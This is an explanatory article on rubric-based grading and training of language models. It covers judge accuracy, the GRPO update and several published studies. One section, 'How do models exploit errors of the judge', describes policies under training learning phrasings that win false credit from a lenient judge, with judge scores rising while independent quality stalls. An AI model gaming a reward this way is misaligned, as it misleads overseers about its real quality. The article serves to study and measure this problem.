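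Bagaria and colleagues also tested the judge directly. Mistral-7B wrote two answers to each of 493 prompts, one intended to meet a criterion and one intended to fail it. A judge that based its grades on the answers should have passed the first and failed the second.

| Answer intended to meet the criterion | Answer intended to fail it | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Not met | 186 (37.7%) |
| Not met | Met | 88 (17.8%) |
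| Met | Met | 107 (21.7%) |
| Not met | Not met | 112 (22.7%) |

A pair counts as correct in the 37.7% figure only if both verdicts are right, so random guessing would score 25%. Of the 986 individual verdicts, 591 (60%) matched the intended result. That is still too inaccurate for a judge to be of any use in scoring individual answers.

Some of the judge's apparent errors may be due to flaws in the medical answers, which Mistral-7B had to write to meet detailed criteria. The researchers inspected the pairs, but a 7-billion-parameter model could easily have missed a requirement. The judge may also have inverted its verdicts on some criteria that describe faults, which could explain part of the 88 pairs with both verdicts reversed. The result is a strong reason to distrust Qwen2.5-7B on this task, but it doesn't establish that much larger judges share the weakness.

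In a second test, the answer stayed the same and Mistral reversed the criterion. The judge changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for one answering model and 32.2% for the other. In nearly all the remaining cases, the judge chose "not met" both times, which can be correct. For example, an answer that tells a user neither to go to hospital nor to stay at home fails both criteria. The verdicts would have to be opposite only if the reversed criterion were a true negation, such as "doesn't tell her to go to hospital".

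### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge can reach the same verdict as a person for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' explanations with clinicians' notes on whether medical answers left out anything important. Only 24.6% of shared "incomplete" verdicts had fully matching reasons. In one case, the clinician's notes said the answer lacked advice to avoid weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's explanation listed missing warnings about when to seek help and about conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

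Two judges can give different reasons for calling an answer incomplete and both be right, because an answer can leave out several things. But a judge can also match many human verdicts by flagging too much. On MedExpert, a set of 540 answers that clinicians had annotated for omissions, GPT-5 Mini, using a model-written checklist, caught essentially every incomplete answer. Its precision was 34%, the same as the share of answers that were incomplete, so it must have flagged nearly everything. Its agreement with the clinicians on the incomplete answers therefore doesn't show that it found what was missing.

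DeLucia and colleagues measured how well judges distinguished complete from incomplete answers using AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one. Chance is 0.50. On MedExpert, no combination of judge and rubric did better than 0.56. On HealthBench, the "clinician" labels were GPT-4.1's verdicts on criteria that physicians had written. Judges without those criteria reached at most 0.66, while the same judges reached 0.85 to 0.93 with them. The researchers excluded the higher scores as circular, since they mainly show that judges with the same checklist agree with GPT-4.1.

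When judges wrongly called an answer incomplete, 50% to 81% of the cases involved gaps that the clinicians considered non-essential. Judges had entirely missed the omission in 49% to 77% of the cases where they wrongly called an answer complete. A stricter judge would therefore not fix these errors, because it would flag more non-essential gaps without necessarily finding the important ones.

People and judges can also notice the same weakness but disagree about whether it matters. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), machine-learning experts graded research plans against criteria extracted from published papers. The experts usually counted a criterion as satisfied if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. They marked 74% of criteria as satisfied for one model's plans and 80% for another's.

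The study's automated grading is stricter. A judge accepts a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan violates none of seven guidelines, such as being specific, well justified and cost-efficient. Judges should therefore confirm most of the failures that experts see and also reject some criteria that experts accept. When three frontier judges followed the guidelines from the human study, their majority vote had a kappa of only 0.297 with the experts' consensus.

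The experts may be wrong in such cases. If the rubric's author wanted a fully specified experiment, a judge that rejects a vague one is applying the criterion more faithfully than a lenient expert. But agreement with another judge doesn't show how strict a judge should be. Goel and colleagues told their smaller training judge to list a plan's weaknesses before grading it, which made it stricter and brought its grades closer to Claude 4 Sonnet's. Because the experts were so lenient, the same change could have moved its grades further from theirs.

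### What a few human labels add

Researchers can settle which reading of a criterion its users intend with a few human verdicts, especially on answers where the readings differ. In the warfarin example, these are the answers that name exactly one warning sign. Suppose a physician's verdict follows the intended reading 80% of the time. The majority of nine independent verdicts would match that reading 98% of the time. By contrast, with 100 randomly chosen answers, researchers could estimate a judge's agreement with physicians only to within about 4 percentage points (one standard error), which is too imprecise to detect many useful edits.

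Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear criteria, and human labels or the original instructions to decide how to rewrite them, but they haven't tested this. The labels should come from more than one person, because nine verdicts by one physician could all reflect the same personal preference. If the physicians split evenly, more labels won't reveal a correct reading, and the rubric's author has to choose a reading or write separate criteria.

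Human labels can also show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient, which a new threshold in the criterion might fix. A new threshold won't help if physicians and the judge accept different answers for different reasons. Asking for a short reason with each label makes such differences easier to see, and would also expose a judge that flags the answers it should but cites the wrong omissions.

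Human labels are less effective when used only to rescale a judge's scores. Mukherjee and colleagues rescaled two trained judges' scores to fit human ratings, but with fewer than about 40 rated answers, they couldn't distinguish the resulting correlation with human ratings from zero. Showing human-rated examples to a trained 24-billion-parameter judge worked better. Its scores had a correlation of 0.184 with human ratings, compared with 0.123 for GPT-5.5. Both correlations are low, and the researchers tested this method on only one model.

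Researchers need a separate set of labels to measure whether new wording helped, because the wording will look better than it is on any labels used to choose it. At least three people should grade each answer in that set. Researchers can then compare a judge with a held-out human grader on equal terms, as Mukherjee and colleagues did, and see how much of the remaining disagreement is ordinary disagreement between people.

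## How are rubric scores used in training, and what do they gain over a single score?

Rubric-based training makes a model more likely to give answers that the training judge scores higher. Models trained this way have mostly done better than models trained on one overall score. The size of the gain is less certain because, in two of the four main studies, a model that helped produce the reward also evaluated the results.

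### One training step

Reinforcement learning is simplest on problems such as arithmetic, where a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this amounts to a rubric with one criterion. Longer rubrics extend reinforcement learning to answers that no program can check. They can also help when a program can check the final answer. Chen and colleagues describe work in which criteria penalized faulty steps in maths solutions that a right-or-wrong reward would have accepted.

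Three of the four studies use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. To tell whether a score is good, a training algorithm needs to know what score to expect on that prompt. Older methods trained a second model, the critic, to predict it. GRPO takes the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt, which saves the cost of a critic. Each answer's advantage is its distance from that average, measured in standard deviations. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) gives the formula as

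$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where *r*ᵢ is the score of answer *i* and *G* is the number of answers in the group.

Suppose the model writes four answers to the warfarin question, and they score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6. The squared distances from it are 0.04, 0, 0 and 0.04, which average 0.02, so the standard deviation is 0.14. The advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. (Software that divides by three instead of four when it calculates the standard deviation gets ±1.22.)

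The update then raises the probability of every token in the first answer and lowers the probability of every token in the last, up to a limit per step. The two middle answers contribute to neither change. Many versions also penalize KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt than they use with other methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt.

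For the same reason, some scoring choices matter less in training than on a benchmark. Before clipping, the net-points and avoided-fault formulas differ only in scale, so they produce identical advantages. Clipping matters because it can give a harmful answer the same advantage as an empty one.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a judge's mistakes when answers are similar. Scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 give the same advantages as the first group. If all four answers deserve 0.6 and the judge wrongly credits one of them with a criterion worth 0.1, that answer gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many prompts, but a mistake that the judge makes every time pushes the model in the same direction at every step.

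The advantage also applies to the whole answer. If the highest-scoring of the four answers explains the bleeding risk and recommends ibuprofen, the update makes both more likely. The model learns to stop recommending ibuprofen only if answers without that recommendation score higher over many groups.

### Separate verdicts or one rating

Gunjal and colleagues trained models with both of their methods for combining criteria. One takes a weighted sum of separate verdicts on the criteria. In the other, a judge reads the whole list and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

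Rating each answer once against the whole checklist did better overall than summing weighted verdicts on the separate criteria, and the paper calls fixed weights "brittle". A judge that sees the whole list can give an answer a very low rating for one omission, or ignore a criterion that doesn't suit an unusual answer. However, a sum over seven or eight weighted verdicts can take many more values than a ten-point rating, which must produce ties in a group of 16 answers, the size used in the paper.

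The wording of the pitfalls might be another reason. A good answer is supposed to earn credit by meeting each pitfall criterion, but the instructions for writing the rubrics said to begin pitfalls with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". In one published example, the pitfall is that the answer doesn't mention the risks of correcting a patient's acidosis too fast. If such items went into the sum unchanged, the model was rewarded for leaving out a warning. A judge reading the whole list would be more likely to recognize that the item describes a mistake. Pitfalls made up 13% of the medical criteria, so this could have made the weighted sum noticeably worse, though the paper doesn't test it.

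### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. Stronger models wrote the prompt-specific rubrics after seeing a reference answer. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini was the training judge throughout, and only the reward changed:

| Reward | What the judge sees besides the prompt and answer | How it scores |
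|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Nothing | One rating, 1 to 10 |
| Rating with reference | A reference answer | One rating, 1 to 10 |
| General rubric | Four criteria, the same for every prompt | Sum of verdicts, equal weights |
| Specific rubric, weighted sum | Criteria for this prompt | Weighted sum of verdicts |
| Specific rubric, whole list | Criteria for this prompt | One rating, 1 to 10 |

Training with the whole-list reward led to higher scores than training with the direct rating, by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Both gains are relative, so a 7% gain over a score of 35%, for example, would be about 2.5 percentage points. The general rubric did worse than the specific ones, and the whole-list reward had a small advantage over the rating with a reference.

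That last comparison is fairer than the headline one, because the rubrics contain information from the reference answers and the direct rating doesn't. A smaller experiment helps to separate the two influences. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| HealthBench score | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
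| Specific rubric, whole list | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the bottom row, the model that wrote the rubric was given the reference answer. A rubric or a reference answer alone adds about 8 points, and the two together add 12. According to the paper, even its weakest rubric variant "significantly surpasses" the rating with a reference, but the difference is 0.3 points, with no error estimate.

The gain probably doesn't come mainly from outside knowledge, although the strong model that wrote these rubrics could have added some even without a reference. In a similar run, Qwen-7B-Instruct, which is no larger than the model in training, wrote the rubrics without references, and the trained model still scored 31.9%.

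The HealthBench results are not independent of the reward, because gpt-4o-mini graded both. Physicians wrote the benchmark's criteria, which gives some protection against a model that merely learned to satisfy the training rubrics, but not against biases in the judge. If gpt-4o-mini gives too much credit to a certain kind of phrase, training rewards the model for using it and HealthBench then overstates the model's improvement. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more trustworthy, because its questions have correct answers and a model is needed only to read replies that a program can't parse.

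Gunjal and colleagues also claim that rubrics make the choice of judge less important. They repeated the medical training with four judges. The rubric improved the final score by 4.7 points with Qwen-7B as judge and 2.6 with gpt-4o-mini, but by only 0.8 with Qwen-32B and 0.1 with Qwen-14B. Scores varied almost as much between judges with the rubric (a range of 2.9 points) as without it (3.4 points).

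### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared checklists with reward models, the usual source of a single score. A reward model is a language model trained, typically on human choices between pairs of answers, to output one number for an answer.

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, and took 130,000 instructions from real conversations. For each instruction, the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read answers of varying quality and wrote a checklist of ways an answer could fail. It then scored answers from 0 to 100 on every item. To reduce noise, the researchers averaged 25 scores for each answer on each item. For items that code can check exactly, such as whether a word appears, they averaged the judge's score with a program's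 result.

The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), not GRPO. The model wrote two answers to each prompt, and the researchers ranked them by their weighted average score on the checklist. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the model to favour the higher-scoring answer in each. They computed all the scores before training began, so the model couldn't keep adapting its answers to the judge over hundreds of rounds. Even so, models in early experiments sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added an item to every checklist that required a direct reply without off-topic material.

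The table compares the checklist with the same 72B judge giving one overall score and with Skywork, a leading reward model. The IFEval figures are averages of its four measures, and the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for style or length.

| Benchmark | Before training | Overall score from the same judge | Skywork | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 76.4 | 78.6 |
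| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, requirements met | 82.6 | 81.5 | 79.4 | 84.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 42.8 | 44.4 | 50.3 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 36.2 | 33.4 | 41.5 | 37.1 |

Only the checklist improved results on all five benchmarks. The title is still too strong, since Skywork did better on the last two, which use ordinary requests from users. The first three test whether an answer meets stated requirements, which is also what the checklist rewards.

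The comparison with the same judge is better evidence of a checklist's value. Training on one overall score from that judge made the model worse on four of the five benchmarks. The checklist condition also used programs, but these explain only part of the difference. On a stricter FollowBench measure, which counts an answer only if it meets every requirement, the model's score rose from 71.4 to 75.3 with programs and to 73.8 without them.

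IFEval checks answers with programs, so its result doesn't depend on a judge. The gain there was 1.3 points, and the researchers noted that their trained models varied moderately on this benchmark. The other four benchmarks rely at least partly on language models as judges. The paper doesn't name these judges, so it's unclear how independent they were of the Qwen model that supplied the reward.

Skywork was also better than the checklist at picking the answer people preferred in a standard test of reward models. On the test's harder chat questions, it was right 89.9% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the checklist. Training with the checklist nevertheless produced better results on three of the five benchmarks, so average accuracy in choosing between answers is evidently a poor guide to how useful a reward will be.

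### Errors among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Chasing the Tail*. They study over-optimization, in which training keeps raising the reward while the real quality of the answers falls. They argue that this happens mainly because the reward misjudges the best answers, and that errors among poor answers do little harm.

The argument starts from the goal of making the expected reward as high as possible minus β times the KL divergence. A smaller β allows the model to move further from its starting point. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by an exponential of its reward:

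$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{old probability} \times e^{r/\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, a reward of 1.0 multiplies an answer's probability by a factor 148 times as large as a reward of 0.5 does. Poor answers soon become so rare that their order in the reward's ranking no longer matters.

Zhang and colleagues then give every answer a true quality between 0 and 1, spread evenly over the starting model's answers. The reward may misplace answers, but it uses the same even spread. Under these assumptions, the KL divergence depends only on β, and the share of the starting model's answers that a trained answer beats is

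$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\int_0^1 q(r)\, w(r)\, dr}{\int_0^1 w(r)\, dr}, \qquad w(r) = e^{r/\beta}$$

where *q*(*r*) is the true quality of an answer with reward *r*. The win rate is therefore an average of true quality in which high-reward answers count for much more. The table applies this formula to a reward that ranks every answer correctly and to two that put half of the answers in reverse order.

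| β | All correct | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Reversing the worse half makes almost no difference once training has gone far enough. Reversing the better half causes over-optimization, in which the win rate rises to 0.63 and then falls while the reward keeps increasing.

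The most limiting assumption is that reward depends only on true quality, so two equally good answers always get the same score. This excludes the most familiar kind of gaming, in which a bad answer scores well because it is long or sounds confident, while an honest answer of the same quality doesn't. The even spread also rules out ties, which are common with rubrics. Ties do less harm than reversals. If every answer in the better half received full marks, heavy training would end up choosing among them at random, for a win rate of about 0.75. Real training runs also stop well before the ideal solution.

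Still, it makes sense for a rubric to include criteria that separate excellent answers from good ones if training will concentrate on the best answers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a first rubric for each prompt, then showed it two strong answers and asked for criteria that would tell them apart. In one medical case, two answers correctly diagnosed a blood clot behind the eye and tied at 18 out of 20. After GPT-4.1 revised the rubric, adding criteria such as the need for urgent imaging, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

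The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini as the training judge. "Good" pairs of answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "diverse" pairs from 16 frontier models. The medical results below give the win rate against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the starting model's answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
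| Reward model trained on those and Gemini's answers | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| First rubric | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric revised with one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Rubric revised with one great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric revised with four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Rubric revised with four great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The first rubric did no better than a reward model on HealthBench and clearly worse on win rate. In this study, the rubric beat the reward model's single score only after revision with strong answers, which also brought in knowledge from stronger models.

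The rubrics' measured accuracy mostly supports the theory. The rubric from one great pair agreed with GPT-4.1 about strong answers more often than the rubric from one good pair (45.8% against 42.2%). It agreed slightly less often about weak answers (66.7% against 67.9%) but trained the better model. These figures count ties as errors, which is why some are below 50%. However, the diverse pairs produced the best model even though their rubrics were a little less accurate on strong answers than those from four great pairs (47.9% against 49.2%). In longer runs, models trained on the first rubrics peaked early and then declined. The revised rubrics delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

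GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the comparisons behind the win rates. Zhang and colleagues chose this so that differences in preference between the rubric writer and the final judge wouldn't distort the results. The win rates therefore measure how well training matched GPT-4.1's preferences, not people's. HealthBench is a somewhat more independent test because physicians wrote its criteria, although its standard judge is also GPT-4.1.

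### Research plans judged by people

The only large human evaluation comes from Goel and colleagues, who trained models to write research plans. Llama 4 Maverick extracted research goals and rubrics from published papers, and Claude 4 Sonnet selected one goal per paper and its ten best criteria. The judge during training was a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3-30B. The judge had the rubric and a reference solution, while the model being trained had only the goal, so grading a plan was easier than writing one.

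The reward was the share of criteria that the plan satisfied. In early experiments, plans grew much longer, since a longer plan is likely to cover more criteria and judges tend to favour length. The researchers therefore subtracted a full point from the reward for any plan over 750 words, so even a plan that met every criterion would score 0 if it exceeded the limit.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared the original and trained models' plans for 100 research goals, with three experts on each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, with an interval of about 5 points either way. On average, they rated its plans 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. Because these experts had no part in the reward, this is the strongest evidence in the four studies that rubric-based training can improve answers in ways that people value.

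When all three experts on a goal agreed, the trained model won 31 times and lost twice. This adds little to the 70% figure, even though it looks more decisive. If each expert had independently favoured the trained model with a probability of 70%, we would expect about 34 unanimous wins and 3 unanimous losses.

The experts chose the trained model's plan in 77% of comparisons for addressing the requirements and 73% for soundness, but in only 44% for clarity and 36% for feasibility. One of the training judge's seven general guidelines was that plans should be efficient in cost and effort, but Goel and colleagues suspect that the judge was poor at assessing this.

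This experiment compares a trained model with an untrained one, so it can't show what a rubric adds to a single score. The closest evidence comes from a 4-billion-parameter model. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that its plans met 12.0% of the criteria before training, 20.9% after training on the seven general guidelines alone, and 29.7% after training on the guidelines and specific criteria together. Claude graded using both the guidelines and the specific criteria, which favours the model trained on both. But a panel of model judges that compared plans without the rubric also preferred that model's plans to the guidelines-only model's 63% of the time.

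Outside machine learning, the results depend on which model judges the plans and whether it grades them against a rubric or compares them directly. Goel and colleagues report relative gains of 12% to 22% when three frontier models graded medical plans and plans for other sciences against rubrics. When the same three models compared medical plans from before and after training, GPT-5 chose the trained model's plan 61% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69%, but Claude 4 Sonnet only 29%. No experts judged the medical plans, but Claude may be the one in error, since on the machine-learning plans it matched the experts' majority choice only half the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.

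## How do models exploit errors of the judge that applies the rubric?

Over-crediting means marking a criterion as met when a stronger reference judge marks it as unmet. On a benchmark this only inflates a score, but in training it also changes the model, because answers that receive undeserved credit become more likely, along with the wording that earned it. The judge stays the same, but the model gradually produces more answers that the judge over-credits. This can happen without the model having any knowledge of the judge, because the model tries many phrasings and training reinforces the ones that score well.

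### One wrong verdict in a group

Suppose the model writes the warfarin answer from the first section, which recommends ibuprofen, in a group with three other answers that recommend no painkiller. The table gives their net-points scores, first with correct verdicts and then after the judge wrongly decides that the ibuprofen answer explains the bleeding risk:

| Answer | Correct score | Advantage | Score with one wrong verdict | Advantage |
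|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, warning signs | 0.70 | +1.41 | 0.70 | +1.51 |
| Hospital only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.90 |
| Hospital only, other wording | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.90 |
| Hospital, warning signs, ibuprofen | 0.30 | −1.41 | 0.60 | +0.30 |

GRPO discourages the ibuprofen answer more than any other when the judge's verdicts are correct. If the judge gets one verdict wrong, GRPO reinforces that answer and discourages the two short but safe ones.

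Judges also distort training when they fail a criterion that the answer meets. But a model can often get around this error by stating the point more plainly, which usually improves the answer. When the judge passes a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, nothing in training pushes the model to fix the answer.

### Credit that survives deletion

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether a judge gives credit based on what the answer contains. They took 1,000 answers that had been marked correct during training and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit removed everything a particular criterion required but kept the general statements around it. The other removed general statements and kept the required content. Two training judges then graded the original and edited answers. The table shows how often a criterion credited in the original was still credited after the edit.

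| Training judge | Without the required content | Without the general statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

In one case, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and the criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ by region, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

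Deleting the substance should have removed nearly all the credit. With GPT-4o-mini, it lowered credit by only 11 points more than deleting general statements did, and with GPT-5.4-mini by 25 points more. The table doesn't mean that 82% of GPT-4o-mini's credits are undeserved, however. Some of the original credits were probably already wrong, in which case there was no required content to delete. The result also depends on GPT-5.5 having deleted everything relevant.

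Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of these judges. The training judge's score rose while the score from a panel of three stronger judges fell. They ran each configuration only once.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked over-crediting during training in more detail. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, using prompt-specific rubrics from the RubricHub collection. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open-weight model, with otherwise identical settings.

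The reference judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no part in the reward. Before training, the researchers compared each candidate training judge with this panel's majority vote on answers from the untrained model:

| Training judge and field | Same verdict as panel | Wrongly "met" | Wrongly "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
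| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Both judges are too generous more often than they are too strict. GPT-4o-mini is much worse than the other judge, but also much cheaper. During training, the judge must check every criterion for 16 answers to each prompt, so researchers often settle for a cheap one.

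Every judge received the same instructions and graded the whole rubric in one call. Using a single call made judges too generous in Huynh and colleagues' InFoBench test. It probably matters less here, because grading medical criteria separately changed agreement with human experts by less than 1.5 points in a side test.

### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the current model answer the same 300 test prompts. They looked for newly credited criteria, which the training judge marked as met this time but not the time before. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three reference judges reject:

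$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every prompt. *w*ₖ is the criterion's weight, *N*ₖ is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and *J*ₖ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the criterion and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented case with four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, before → now | Reference judges who accept | Newly credited? | Rejected by all? |
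|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the user to hospital | 5 | met → met | 3 of 3 | No | No |
| Explains the bleeding risk | 3 | not met → met | 0 of 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Names warning signs | 2 | not met → met | 3 of 3 | Yes | No |
| Says to tell the doctors about the warfarin | 3 | not met → met | 1 of 3 | Yes | No |

The new credits are worth 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 points, and the panel unanimously rejects 3 of those points, so the rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The last criterion doesn't count as exploitation because only two of the three reference judges reject it.

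| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its score rose steeply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. When GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge, the two scores stayed close. Mahmoud and colleagues also repeated the medical run on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The larger models got higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

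The rate is the share of newly gained credit that is false, so it can rise even when the model gains no more false credit than before. For example, if a model gains 100 points of real credit and 64 points of false credit in an early interval, the rate is 39%. If it gains only 34 points of real credit in a later interval and again gains 64 points of false credit, the rate is 65%. Some false credit would appear even if the model learned nothing, because verdicts on borderline criteria can change by chance from one checkpoint to the next.

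The two score curves are better evidence of gaming. The training judge's score kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, and chance reversals can't explain this because they roughly cancel out in a total. Late in the medical run, about two-thirds of the newly credited weight was for things that no reference judge could find in the answers, as measured by the exploitation rate.

### Three ways to earn false credit

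To find out what the training judges were getting wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 false credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations, then wrote a sentence about why the training judge had failed. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into types. The examples below are invented.

| Type of error | Share | Criterion | What the answer says |
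|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Names two warning signs and says how long to watch for them | Names two warning signs |
| Infers something unstated | 34.6% | Explains that warfarin raises the risk of bleeding in the skull | Tells her to go to hospital because she takes warfarin |
| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | Says that she needs a CT scan of her head | Says that doctors may want to run some tests |

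For compound criteria, the judge usually overlooked one of several joined requirements (32.9% of all cases) and rarely accepted a list that was too short (3.1%). It overlooked requirements even though the instructions were to mark such a criterion as met only if the answer met every part. The judges in Van der Kuil and colleagues' study made the same mistake with the original version of the checklist.

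The judge sometimes inferred the whole claim (17.9%) and sometimes a missing reason, contrast or qualification (16.6%). When it matched too loosely, it mostly accepted an answer on the right general topic (21.1%), and otherwise accepted a related but different concept.

GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed between fields or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect fundamental limits of grading with rubrics, not the weaknesses of a particular model.

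That is possible, but their method may have made the errors look more alike than they were. They told GPT-5.4 to leave out the subject matter and describe only the logical structure of each failure. The two judges also used the same rubrics, and any judge will make many errors on compound criteria if the rubrics contain many of them. The error types also overlap. If a criterion asks for a recommendation and a reason, and the answer gives only the recommendation, the error could belong in either of the first two rows.

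### Did the answers get worse?

The panel graded with the same rubrics used to train the model. As an outside check on the medical runs, Mahmoud and colleagues tested each checkpoint on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as judge. The last column of the table shows the panel's score for the run with the weak judge.

| Training step | HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini run | HealthBench, GPT-OSS-120B run | Panel's score, GPT-4o-mini run |
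|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.246 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.365 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 | 0.369 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 | 0.379 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 | 0.360 |

With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then declined. The paper reports that the decline erased 25% of the earlier gain, but its scores give 19%. With the strong judge, the score rose until step 350 and then held steady. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall in *Rubric Dropout* when they trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as judge and checked its answers with a stronger judge.

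The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge still finished well above its starting score on HealthBench, with about 60% of the gain that the strong judge produced. Over-crediting therefore reduced the gain on this benchmark but didn't eliminate it. However, HealthBench also grades with a rubric, so it can miss faults that its criteria don't cover. Reference judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers even to those from the medical run with the strong judge.

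### How far to trust the panel

The exploitation rate is only as accurate as the reference judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The figures below are macro F1 scores, multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel, counting only unanimous rejections as "not met" | 80.5 | 80.3 |

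GPT-OSS-120B matches the experts almost exactly as well as the panel does. The panel rejects 15% to 28% of GPT-OSS-120B's new credits, but the panel may be wrong in many of those cases. The claim that stronger judges reduce gaming but don't eliminate it depends partly on those rejections.

The researchers also describe their exploitation rates as a conservative lower bound on gaming as humans would judge it. Requiring all three judges to agree protects against one judge's quirks but not against a strictness that all three share, and the experts who graded research plans for Goel and colleagues were much more lenient than model judges. The comparison with experts used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, models that had not been trained to score well with these judges. The panel might do better or worse on answers from models that had been.

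The findings about GPT-4o-mini are more secure, because that judge agrees less with experts and because the panel and HealthBench both show progress stalling while the scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising. But the researchers trained each configuration only once, so the exact step at which progress stopped could be partly due to chance. In medicine, exploitation rose similarly across all three model sizes, which partly makes up for the lack of repeat runs, but the science results have no such check.

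### A stopping signal without a panel

In all four main runs, the training judge's score peaked at or next to the last checkpoint, so it gave no reason to stop training early. A panel can show when to stop, but it needs three calls to expensive models for every answer. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the model in training and the rubrics.

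At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the model's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the model found those answers with the rubric in view, and how probable it found the same answers with only the prompt. The gap is the average difference:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{prompt only}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

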